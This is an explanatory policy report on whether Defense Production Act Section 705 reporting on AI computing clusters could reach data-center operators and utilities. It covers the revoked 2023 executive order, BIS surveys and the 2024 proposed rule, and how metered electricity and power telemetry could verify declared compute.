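# Could Defense Production Act reporting be extended from AI developers to data-center operators and utilities?

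## Section 705 and the companies that hold the records

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 US law that lets the President direct, fund and study industry for the national defense. Section 705 of the Act lets the President compel private parties to provide information. An October 2023 executive order relied on the Act to require companies that built powerful AI models or owned large computing clusters to report them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. To determine whether the same power could lawfully reach the other companies that house the computers and sell the electricity, one has to know which records each company holds.

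Suppose an AI developer trains a model on its own chips but has no building to house them. It leases a hall from a colocation provider, which rents data-center space, power and cooling to tenants who own their computers. The provider buys its electricity from the local utility.

In an ordinary colocation arrangement, the developer owns and runs the computers. Its logs show which chips it used for which model and for how long, and often how much power each server drew. The colocation provider owns the building and runs the switchgear, backup generators and cooling. It usually meters the power going into each tenant's hall for billing, but it does not ordinarily see what the tenant's computers are calculating. The utility owns the wires and the billing meter at the edge of the site. If that meter showed 60 megawatts, for example, the figure would cover every tenant plus the chillers and lights,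 and the utility might not know that 20 of the 60 went to one developer's hall. All of these readings count as metered energy data, whether they are monthly bills or measurements taken every few minutes.

Many developers own no chips and rent computing time from a cloud provider. The provider owns and runs the machines, and it knows which customer rented how many of them and when. It may own the building or lease space in a colocation data center. When a company trains models in data centers it built for itself, it is both developer and operator, and the utility is the only other company involved.

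Data-center operators appear to hold figures on their own electricity use. In March, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US Energy Department's statistical agency, opened three voluntary pilot surveys. It had identified 196 companies running data centers in the regions it chose, and it planned to ask each for the energy use of at least one site (EIA, 2026). The agency probably expects companies to keep these figures, though a pilot can also test whether they do.

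### What Section 705 contains

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. The original law had seven titles, according to *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), testimony from the Congressional Research Service. Four of them let the President requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control credit, and Congress let those four lapse after the war. Title I lets the President make a company put defense orders ahead of its other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains the general provisions, including Section 705. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it.

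Section 705 appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It is about a page long, and most of the power it grants is in the long opening sentence.

Section 705 covers "any person", which the Act defines to include corporations. It is not limited to particular industries or to companies with defense contracts. The President may obtain information from any such person, require reports, inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The President may also require "the keeping of such records", which could matter more for electricity than the other powers. A company that stores only monthly totals cannot produce five-minute readings a year later, so the government would have to tell it in advance to store them.

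The President may do all this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and Congress did not define "otherwise". A regulation sets a standing duty for everyone it covers, while a subpoena is a formal order to a named person that a court can enforce.

Section 705 also limits the purpose of a request. The President must consider the information "necessary or appropriate" for enforcing or administering the DPA, or the regulations and orders under it. The President has wide latitude in judging what is necessary, but the information must serve some function under the Act. The simplest case is a Title I order. If the government has told a steel mill to fill a Navy contract first, it may ask for the mill's delivery records to see whether it did.

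In December 2003, Congress added a second sentence, under which the authority in Section 705 "includes the authority to obtain information in order to perform industry studies". These studies assess whether the US industrial base can support the national defense, which the Act defines to include more than the military. The Commerce Department had already been running such studies, and requiring answers to them, since the mid-1980s, as its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in the Federal Register (2015). BIS viewed the amendment as clarifying an existing authority.

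The third sentence limits the first two. It requires the President to issue regulations ensuring that officials use the power only after a "competent authority" has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and that "no adequate and authoritative data are available" from a federal or other responsible agency. Under this second requirement, the existing-data condition, the government must check its own files before it compels a private company to provide records.

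Those files contain little about data-center electricity. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's national estimate, relies on a model of equipment shipments and the power each device draws rather than meter readings. The EIA states that no source comprehensively measures energy use at data centers, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), and on November 27 it proposed an annual survey to fill the gap.

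The rest of Section 705 is about what happens when somebody refuses, and about what the government owes to somebody who complies.

If a person ignores a subpoena, the President can apply to a federal district court wherever that person lives, is found or does business. The court can order the person to testify or produce documents, and can punish disobedience as contempt. Section 706, the neighboring provision, does not require a subpoena. If the government shows that someone has violated the Act or is about to, a court must grant an injunction or a compliance order, and the government need not post a bond. Anyone convicted of *willfully* failing to do what Section 705 requires can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to one year, or both. The maximum fine was $1,000 until Congress raised it in 1992. Because $10,000 is a trivial sum for a data-center operator, the serious threats are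 contempt and, for an individual, prison.

*A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found surprisingly little litigation under the DPA outside the review of foreign investment, and most of the leading cases date from the 1950s. The brief also notes that when George H. W. Bush signed the 1992 renewal, he warned that in peacetime Section 705 "would intrude inappropriately in the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

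Section 705 gives the person who answers some practical protections. A company does not have to hand over its original books if it supplies a copy certified under oath or agrees with the government on what the books contain. A person under subpoena may bring a lawyer and make a record of the testimony. If the President deems the information confidential, or the person supplying it asks for confidential treatment, nobody may publish or disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, the same penalty as for a company officer who willfully refuses to answer.

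### Which department may ask

Federal agencies send out DPA questionnaires under powers delegated by the president. President Obama's *Executive Order 13603* (2012) still sets the basic division of those powers. Under section 104(d) of the order, the Secretary of Commerce analyzes industries to assess the industrial base, in cooperation with Defense, Homeland Security and other agencies. Section 802 of the order delegates the DPA's Title VII powers, including Section 705, to each agency head for use "in carrying out" the functions the order gives that agency.

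The Secretary of Energy therefore has a route to Section 705 as well. The 2012 order gives the Energy Department the Title I powers over all forms of energy, which it defines to include electricity and its distribution and use. Section 802's list of functions that carry the subpoena power expressly includes those Title I functions but, oddly, omits the industry analyses. The list opens with "shall include", so it need not be complete, and BIS wrote its own regulations on the assumption that it can subpoena a company that ignores a survey.

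President Trump has changed the delegation of Defense Production Act powers twice this year. The March 13 order (Federal Register, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act*, 2026) let the Secretary of Energy act independently of Commerce in using certain powers to maximize domestic energy supplies. *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), an analysis of that order by the law firm Covington, suggests that energy-focused DPA policy could gradually move from Commerce to Energy, which would affect the energy supply of AI data centers. The September 8 order (White House, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act*, 2026) gave the Secretary of the Interior a share of the energy powers. Neither order changed section 104 or 802, so the industry surveys remain with Commerce.

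### A BIS survey from start to finish

Within Commerce, BIS does this work. Its industrial base surveys are mandatory questionnaires, governed by rules it adopted in 2015 (15 CFR Part 702). One example is its survey of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that produce a medicine's effect.

A survey begins with a request from another part of the government. For the *U.S. Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient Survey*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's partner was an office of the Department of Health and Human Services that deals with medical supply chains. According to the survey document, the main aim was to understand the supply network behind American drug manufacturing and find its weak points, such as dependence on a single source or region.

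The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then has to define the scope and purpose, and staff "of appropriate competence and authority" must confirm that both fit its powers under the DPA. They also check for duplication. Part 702, which BIS reprints for the companies it surveys, slightly rewords the existing-data condition to say that a survey may not duplicate adequate and authoritative data "already available to BIS". The words "to BIS" matter because, as BIS explained in the Federal Register notice, it may ask for information identical to what another federal agency has if it cannot get it from that agency. The standard example is the Census Bureau, which collects some basic corporate data but cannot legally release information on specific companies.

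The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) next prepares the questionnaire. *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a 2025 filing with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), gives the fullest account of this stage. BIS sends a draft to experts in government and universities and to companies in the target industry, then revises it based on their comments. OMB must also approve the questionnaire under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the general law on federal forms. If the form lacks a valid OMB control number, recipients don't have to respond and can't be penalized for not responding. BIS keeps a standing approval for surveys of this type, which shortens the wait.

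The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and its partner agency choose survey recipients based on who is likely to have relevant information. In 2015, BIS claimed that it could survey a company whether its connection to the industry was "proximate or remote", and gave the example of a raw-material supplier several transactions away from the finished product. For the drug survey, BIS announced that it would question hundreds of manufacturers, distributors, suppliers and customers.

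Each company surveyed receives a letter with a deadline and directions to a spreadsheet. The pharmaceutical form issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has fifteen sections. A company had to name everyone holding 5 percent or more of the voting rights in its ultimate parent. It also had to list each relevant facility's location, operating status, share of capacity used in 2023 and year of latest drug-safety inspection. Other sections cover suppliers, customers, employment, finances and capital equipment. BIS estimated that the form would take an average of 20 hours to complete. An equivalent form for data centers could presumably include a line for electricity, but the drug survey shows that the usual level of detail is annual figures for each facility.

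The first page of the survey carries the notice that a response "is required by law", with the criminal penalty underneath. Under Part 702, an incomplete response is noncompliant, as when BIS asks for specific figures and a company sends totals. BIS can exempt a company that has no physical presence in the United States, has no association with the subject of the survey, has been in business for less than a year, or closed more than a year ago. It can also exempt a company if answering would be impractical or take an undue amount of time. Requesting an exemption does not pause the deadline, and extensions are generally for two weeks at most.

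Under Part 702, a private non-disclosure agreement does not excuse a company from answering a survey. BIS holds that the duty to answer comes from the DPA and overrides any contract between the recipient and its customers or suppliers. A colocation provider that had promised to keep a tenant's power use secret could not cite that promise to refuse a valid survey.

If a company still does not answer, BIS may issue a subpoena, and after that the government may go to the district court. It is hard to tell how often this happens, but BIS's planning figures do not suggest that it pursues every missing response. BIS expects to survey about 28,000 companies a year, but its estimate of the cost to industry assumed that only 75 percent would reply. It budgeted for four employees to run the whole program.

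BIS treats all responses as confidential without waiting for a request, and only the Under Secretary who heads the bureau can decide that the national defense calls for disclosure. For the drug survey, BIS promised not to share individual answers with any non-government entity except in aggregate form, but it did not promise to keep them from other agencies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) typically asks for three years of past data and one year of estimates, and its final report usually follows 12 to 18 months after the original request. In 2015 it described its surveys as "one-time exercises". Collecting electricity meter data, which updates every few minutes, would depart from this practice, as would the quarterly reporting that BIS proposed for AI companies in September 2024. AI would not be a new subject, since BIS's 2025 filing listed a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment"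 among the surveys it had recently conducted.

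## Computing-cluster reports from the 2023 order to its revocation in 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also applied to private companies. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring the reports on AI models and computing clusters. The stated purpose was to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" (Federal Register, 2023).

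### What Section 4.2 required

The duty on developers covered companies that were building a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to build one. The term meant a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. These companies had to report their current and planned training activities, how they protected those activities from sophisticated attackers, and who owned and who possessed the model's weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons.

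The order required much less information from cluster owners than from AI developers. Companies, individuals and other organizations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large-scale computing cluster had to report that fact, along with the cluster's location and total computing power. The duty applied whatever the cluster's purpose, so a weather-forecasting center with enough of the right hardware would have had to report even if it never trained an AI model. The order did not require information about a cluster's electricity use, its customers or the work it was doing. The words "on an ongoing basis" appear only in the developers' clause, so a cluster owner could have read the order as requiring one report per cluster.

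Biden left the lasting thresholds to the Secretary of Commerce and set interim ones until the Secretary acted. A model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, the figure was 10²³. A computing cluster counted if it met all of these conditions:

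- its machines sat together in a single data center;
- data-center networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connected them "transitively", meaning directly or through one another;
- it had a theoretical maximum computing capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second could perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold for models, in about a month. At its theoretical maximum it would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, but real training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of the maximum.

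*The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, put the order's cluster threshold at around 50,000 Nvidia H100s, the company's leading AI chip at the time. The order's separate threshold for models was about 318 times the computing OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The firm expected some companies to build just below the thresholds, especially those that did not want to share sensitive information with the government.

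Section 4.2 dealt separately with cloud providers, which it called "Infrastructure as a Service" providers. Biden told Commerce to propose regulations requiring them to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. For this he relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law on national emergencies with a foreign source, rather than the DPA. So the drafters named cloud providers when they wanted to reach them as a class. They did not name data-center landlords or utilities anywhere in Section 4.2.

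### The survey of January 2024

BIS issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. In the Federal Register that September, BIS (2024) wrote that it had sent the survey to companies it believed were building models that might count as dual-use foundation models, or had plans to build them. It did not name the companies there or say how many there were. BIS called the survey a pilot in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) described the recipients only as "selected AI companies".

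The answers are not public either, because BIS treats survey responses as confidential. Later comments from a trade association, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), give a few clues about the questions. SIIA suggested that BIS revise the set of benchmarks it collected on models' general performance, focus less on whether a company would "pause" development, and be more realistic about the role of outside evaluators. Presumably the survey had asked about all three, but these topics concern models and do not show how much BIS asked about clusters.

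BIS wrote in September 2024 that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". If so, the companies probably had more to report about their plans than about finished models.

BIS chose recipients by looking for companies that built models, so a company that owned a large cluster and rented it out might never have received a form. A colocation provider is even less likely to have received one.

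### The proposed rule of September 2024

The existing survey regulations require no reporting until BIS issues a survey, as Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* explained. On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed a new section of those regulations that would make reporting automatic and quarterly.

BIS tied the proposal to the defense industry, arguing that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals-intelligence equipment were already using AI models and would need more powerful ones to stay competitive. It said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies were developing such models, planned to, or had "the computing hardware necessary" to do so. The government might then decide to stimulate development. Inside Government Contracts, a legal blog, read this partly as a sign that the government was eager to buy AI for defense.

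The proposed rule applied to any "covered U.S. person". That meant any American citizen or permanent resident, any organization formed under US law, including its foreign branches, and any individual located in the United States. In practice, who had to report would have depended on the thresholds, and BIS changed several of them.

| | Interim threshold in the 2023 order | Threshold in the proposed rule |
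|---|---|---|
| General AI model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The same |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's location | A single data center | No condition |
| Cluster's networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster's maximum capacity | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, "without sparsity" |

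The words "without sparsity" could double the number of chips needed to reach the threshold. Sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero, and chipmakers often advertise speeds that assume it. Morrison Foerster based its estimate of 50,000 chips on Nvidia's figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, which assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, an H100 performs about half as many operations per second, so a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them. But BIS did not specify the number format. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a company that counted 8-bit operations would need about 50,000.

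BIS also dropped the condition that the machines share a data center. A developer could then have had a single reportable cluster spread across two buildings with different landlords, provided the networking between them was fast enough.

For example, a cloud company planning to take delivery of a large cluster in September would have had to email BIS a notice by April 15, because that notice covered plans through October 15. BIS would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. It would have had 14 days to correct any answer BIS found incomplete and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. The company would then have had to write to BIS every quarter, even if only to affirm that it had nothing new to report. After seven consecutive affirmations, it could have stopped.

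The proposed text left some doubt about whether companies had to keep reporting clusters already in operation. It required a notice when someone was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, but BIS wrote in its accompanying explanation that companies would keep filing for as long as they met the reporting requirements. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) found the obligation unclear and asked BIS to let a company simply affirm that a cluster it had already reported was still in operation. SIIA also asked BIS to clarify the point, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024).

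#### What BIS could ask about a cluster

The proposed rule listed four topics that BIS's follow-up questions had to address. Training activities, model weights and red-team results came from the order's clause on developers. BIS added the fourth, which covered other information about the safety and reliability of models or about activities or risks "that present concerns to U.S. national security". None of the four was about computing clusters, even though the order required reports of their location and computing power. BIS could still have asked about clusters, because its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics.

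The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, asked BIS to add a fifth topic covering the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters. It suggested asking companies for the types and quantities of chips in each cluster, how much of the cluster's work was training rather than running finished models for users, and data on large customers.

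MIRI also wanted BIS to collect "the total power usage" of each cluster, any plans to upgrade its power infrastructure, and information on long-term agreements with electricity providers. This was the closest any comment discussed here came to requesting metered energy data. MIRI did not specify how often to measure usage, so a single annual total would have met the request. It expected the company reporting the cluster to provide the figures and did not suggest asking the landlord or the utility.

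Industry worried about how broad the questions could be. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, reported that OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to use it only for the purpose stated in Biden's order. Anthropic asked for semiannual reports, more time to answer and changes to some definitions. Neither company objected to mandatory reporting itself, but the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, did, arguing that the DPA is a law for emergencies.

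#### Burden and confidentiality

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies passed the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies reported, that would be about 333 hours each, or nearly 17 times the 20 hours that BIS allowed for its survey of drug manufacturers.

CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber called the estimate too low, but none offered its own figure. The Chamber said a report would involve the staff who ran the computers, the staff who tested the models, lawyers, and the business teams that forecast customers' computing needs. It asked for annual reports, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted semiannual ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, considered the cost of reporting minimal compared with that of developing a large model or running a cluster in its *Comment on BIS Reporting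 Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024).

It is hard to tell who was right about the total, but most of the work the Chamber described seems to come from the questions about models. An operator already knows where its cluster is and which chips are in it, so reporting only the facts in the order's cluster clause would have taken far less than 333 hours.

The trade associations also worried about leaks. BIS planned to receive notifications by email, and SIIA warned that sending an encrypted attachment in one email and its password in another would not help if somebody broke into the inbox. CCIA asked BIS to publish its security protocols, collect as little data as possible, and state that the reports were exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. MIRI agreed that the information was sensitive but did not want BIS to collect too little because of that.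 It proposed tiers of secrecy, with the strictest for algorithmic secrets and perhaps for the location of model weights.

### Whether a colocation provider would "possess" a cluster

Consider again a developer that keeps its own chips in a hall leased from a colocation provider, and suppose that the chips pass the threshold. The developer plainly had to report them under the 2023 order. Whether its landlord had to report them too depends on the word "possess", which neither Biden nor BIS defined. (BIS did define "knowledge", a word that the proposed section does not otherwise use.)

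One can reasonably argue that the landlord possesses the cluster. Possession is different from ownership, and the drafters seem to have recognized this, because they asked developers about the "ownership and possession" of model weights. A company that buys a cluster already "acquires" it, so "possess" ought to cover someone else as well. The landlord also has considerable physical control, because it houses and guards the machines and can cut off their power.

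Still, the landlord probably does not possess the cluster. Under the common law, a warehouse that takes custody of goods possesses them, but someone who rents out a storage unit generally does not possess the tenant's furniture. An ordinary colocation hall is more like the storage unit, because the tenant installs and runs the machines and usually decides who may touch them. Excluding the landlord would not make the word "possess" redundant, since it would still cover companies that already had clusters when Biden signed the order.

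A colocation provider would also struggle to write the report. BIS defined a large-scale cluster as "computing hardware" above the threshold, so whoever reports one has to know its network speed and maximum performance. The provider does not ordinarily know either and would have to ask the tenant, who would be reporting the same cluster anyway.

BIS does not seem to have intended the proposal to cover landlords. Its press release described the proposal as a requirement for "the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers", and the companies in its estimate of zero to 15 were all technology companies. Willfully failing to report also carries a criminal penalty, and courts tend to resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal provision in favor of the accused, who here would be the landlord.

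A provider that does more than rent out space probably does possess the servers if it owns them and leases them to the tenant, or runs them under a management contract. A cloud provider possesses its machines even when a single customer has rented all of them, though it is less clear whether that customer possesses them too. A utility owns only the wires and a meter, so it does not possess the cluster on any plausible reading.

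It would help to know what data-center companies thought "possess" meant, but CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber did not raise the question in their comments, although the Chamber's reference to customers' computing needs suggests that it had heard from cloud providers. Bullock does not mention the question when describing Anthropic's and OpenAI's comments. The lack of discussion is only weak evidence about colocation providers, which may have assumed that the proposal did not apply to them.

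The comment that came nearest was from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) observed that developers often do not own or directly control the chips they train on. Chaudhry wanted BIS to keep a registry of large groups of advanced chips, collect reports from chipmakers on big purchases and from developers on the hardware they used, and compare the reports. Chaudhry also proposed that "US data centers (or 'cloud providers')" report the type and number of their chips, and argued that data centers are well placed to notice spikes in use that may indicate a large training run. Treating data centers and cloud providers as the same thing overlooks colocation providers, which might well see a spike in power use but often could not count the chips.

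The limit on who had to report came from the wording of the 2023 order. Section 705 covers "any person", so a later president who wanted reports from colocation providers could name them instead of relying on the word "possess".

### The revocation and its legal effect

Bullock predicted in October 2024 that BIS would put some amended version of the proposed rule into effect unless the next administration scrapped it. Donald Trump won the presidential election the following month and revoked the 2023 order, along with dozens of Biden's other orders, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

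Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He told his advisers on science, AI and national security to work with the agencies to review actions already taken under the 2023 order, and to identify any that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. The agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as appropriate and consistent with the law.

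There was little cluster reporting to rescind because BIS had already collected the answers to its 2024 survey and had only proposed the quarterly reports. A proposed rule is not binding, so no company ever had to file a quarterly report.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have finished the rule. In early 2026, a tracking site still listed *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal, with no final rule. It is less clear whether BIS has formally withdrawn the proposal, but that makes little practical difference. BIS cited the 2023 order as part of its legal authority and took most of the required topics from that order. To revive the quarterly reports, BIS would have to rewrite the proposal's legal basis, and after two years it would probably want to ask for public comment again.

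The revocation removed the interim thresholds and Biden's instruction to collect the reports. It also removed the only presidential text that expressly required owners of large clusters to identify themselves.

The revocation left in place Section 705, which only Congress can amend or repeal. It also left in place President Obama's 2012 delegation of DPA powers, which BIS had relied on in the proposed rule along with Biden's instruction. BIS's regulations for one-time surveys remained in force too. BIS could therefore probably still send cluster owners a one-time questionnaire without a new order from the President, if it met the ordinary conditions for a survey. A quarterly reporting requirement would need a new regulation.

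Companies' answers to the 2024 survey also remained legally confidential after Trump revoked the order, because Section 705 itself restricts BIS from publishing them.

No federal requirement to report AI models or computing clusters appears to have replaced the 2023 order. Trump's order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement. According to a law firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Federal agencies were to decide which models qualify through a classified test of their cyberattack and defense abilities, so the size of a company's cluster would not determine whether its models qualify. The order imposes no duties on developers and expressly creates no licensing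 requirement. The annual data-center survey that the EIA proposed in November is an energy survey and is still only a proposal.

The order's threshold for models is still in use after its revocation. Latham & Watkins noted that by June 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

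## What electricity readings would add to a cluster report

The 2023 order required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. Officials would have had to take the owners' word for both. The reports would not have told them about clusters whose owners did not report, or how heavily the reported machines were being used. Electricity readings might help with all three problems, because busy chips use a lot of power and someone other than their owner often meters it.

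The usefulness of the readings depends on the size of the load. A cluster at the reporting threshold could need 7 to 168 megawatts, depending on its chips and how the owner counts their operations.

### From computing power to megawatts

Take a cluster exactly at the proposed rule's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, without sparsity. Suppose that it consists of Nvidia H100s and that its owner counts 16-bit operations. Each chip performs about 990 trillion of these per second once sparsity is left out, according to Nvidia's datasheet. No further adjustment is necessary. BIS wanted companies to count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, which it described in the Federal Register as the industry convention. The cluster therefore needs

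10²⁰ ÷ (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 chips.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but the ordinary processors, memory and fans in its server also draw power. Nvidia gives a maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip and 129 megawatts for the cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives nearly the same figure, about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s.

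Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, allows an extra 30 to 110 percent for cooling, and uses 60 percent for small clusters hidden in ordinary buildings. A large, purpose-built data center should be at the efficient end of that range. Adding 30 percent brings the total to about 168 megawatts.

Nvidia has published figures for a whole site using its current generation of chips, Vera Rubin. A 100-megawatt data center holds 40,000 Rubin chips, which together perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second without sparsity. At that ratio, a cluster at the threshold would need 25,000 chips and 62.5 megawatts. The power figure presumably includes cooling, but it assumes Nvidia's own site design, and an ordinary data center might need more.

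Servers rarely draw their maximum power for long, and Parshall puts the draw of H100 servers in practice at about 80 percent of their rated power. If both sites run at 80 percent for a 30-day month of 720 hours, the H100 cluster uses 168 × 0.8 × 720, or about 97,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), and the Rubin cluster uses 36,000 MWh. The H100 cluster's average load of 134 megawatts is roughly that of 110,000 American homes.

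Because BIS left the number format open, an owner could also count operations on shorter numbers, which these chips perform faster. The same arithmetic then gives very different answers:

| Chip and number format | Chips at the threshold | Site's maximum power | Monthly energy at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 101,000 | 168 MW | 97,000 MWh |
| H100, 8-bit | 51,000 | 84 MW | 48,000 MWh |
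| Rubin, 16-bit | 25,000 | 62.5 MW | 36,000 MWh |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 5,700 | 14 MW | 8,200 MWh |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 2,900 | 7 MW | 4,100 MWh |

Even the last row is several times the EIA's one-megawatt threshold for surveying a data center.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, the power needed to reach a fixed computing threshold halves roughly every 18 months. Rubin chips went into production about four years after the H100, so the power needed would have fallen by a factor of 6.6. The table shows that it fell by a factor of about 6 for 8-bit operations but only 2.7 for 16-bit ones, so much of the recent gain has come from using numbers with fewer bits.

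BIS expected to update its thresholds as the technology advanced. A threshold in megawatts would also need updating, but downward rather than upward. If the government had told utilities to report every customer averaging over 100 megawatts, they would have reported the H100 cluster but not the Rubin cluster with the same 16-bit computing power.

### Checking a declared cluster at three meters

Electricity readings can show that a site has more hardware than its owner reported, but a low reading proves little. Suppose an owner reports 25,000 Rubin chips at a site. Running at full power all month, the site could use at most 45,000 MWh. If the reading is 90,000 MWh, there must be other equipment on the site. If it is 10,000 MWh, the owner may have exaggerated, or the machines may have been idle for most of the month. The highest load in the month is a better guide to size than total energy,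 because a cluster that ran for one week in four would look a quarter of its real size from its monthly total but about the right size from its peak.

It is harder to work out from power readings how much computing the machines did. The energy each operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured these effects on Nvidia A100s, an older chip. In the worst case, someone with only the power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's maximum output in the declared format. The paper reduced this to about 6 percent, but only by assuming that an inspector could rerun the declared work and observe the chip's settings.

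The result also depends on where the meter is.

The utility's revenue meter would be the hardest meter for a developer to falsify, and it is accurate. Parshall notes that meters made for large customers are typically accurate to 0.2 percent or better. On a 134-megawatt load, a 0.2 percent error is about 270 kilowatts, equivalent to about 200 H100s. The allowance for cooling affects the chip estimate far more. If the official assumed 60 percent instead of 30, the same reading would imply 82,000 chips instead of 101,000.

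A revenue meter also combines the usage of all the tenants at a colocation site, so one developer's cluster can look larger than it is. On-site generation causes the opposite error, because the meter measures only the electricity the site buys. If the H100 cluster had its own gas plant producing 100 megawatts, the utility would record 34 megawatts and the cluster would look a quarter of its real size. The official would also need the plant's output to correct for this.

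A colocation provider's tenant meter avoids most of these problems. It measures the power used in a single hall, whether from the grid or an on-site generator, and usually excludes the shared chillers. The provider has no obvious reason to help a tenant hide machines, although a large tenant has some influence over the provider.

But the provider doesn't usually know which chips are in the hall, and an electricity reading is of little use without that information. Twenty megawatts could supply about 15,700 H100s, which together reach about a sixth of the threshold in 16-bit operations, or at least 8,000 Rubin chips, which together reach nearly three times the threshold in 4-bit operations.

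The developer's rack-level readings fill that gap, because the developer can match them to its list of chips and its log of jobs. Of these records, only the rack-level readings could directly show that 20,000 chips were training a particular model while 5,000 processed users' questions. Because the readings come from the company under scrutiny, an official would want to compare their total with the tenant meter. A total well below the meter reading would suggest that the developer had left out some racks.

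### Telling training from other computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggested that power draw might distinguish AI development from deployment. Three research teams tested versions of this idea in 2026, and their results depended heavily on how close to the chip they measured power and how often.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already produce. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine signals, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. A classifier trained on these records distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It missed about 1 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3 percent of other work. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads. A developer could supply these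 readings with little effort, but it also controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that some hardware protection would stop an operator from falsifying the readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, got around that by clamping a probe to the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampling it 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings, they could separate training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights, because that step strains memory more than arithmetic. The most effective disguise mixed brief updates to a small part of the model with long stretches of inference. The detector caught it between 48 and 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent once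 they added a rule for detecting the dip in power. They tested only one chip in a laboratory, and an inspector would have to get inside the servers to use the same method.

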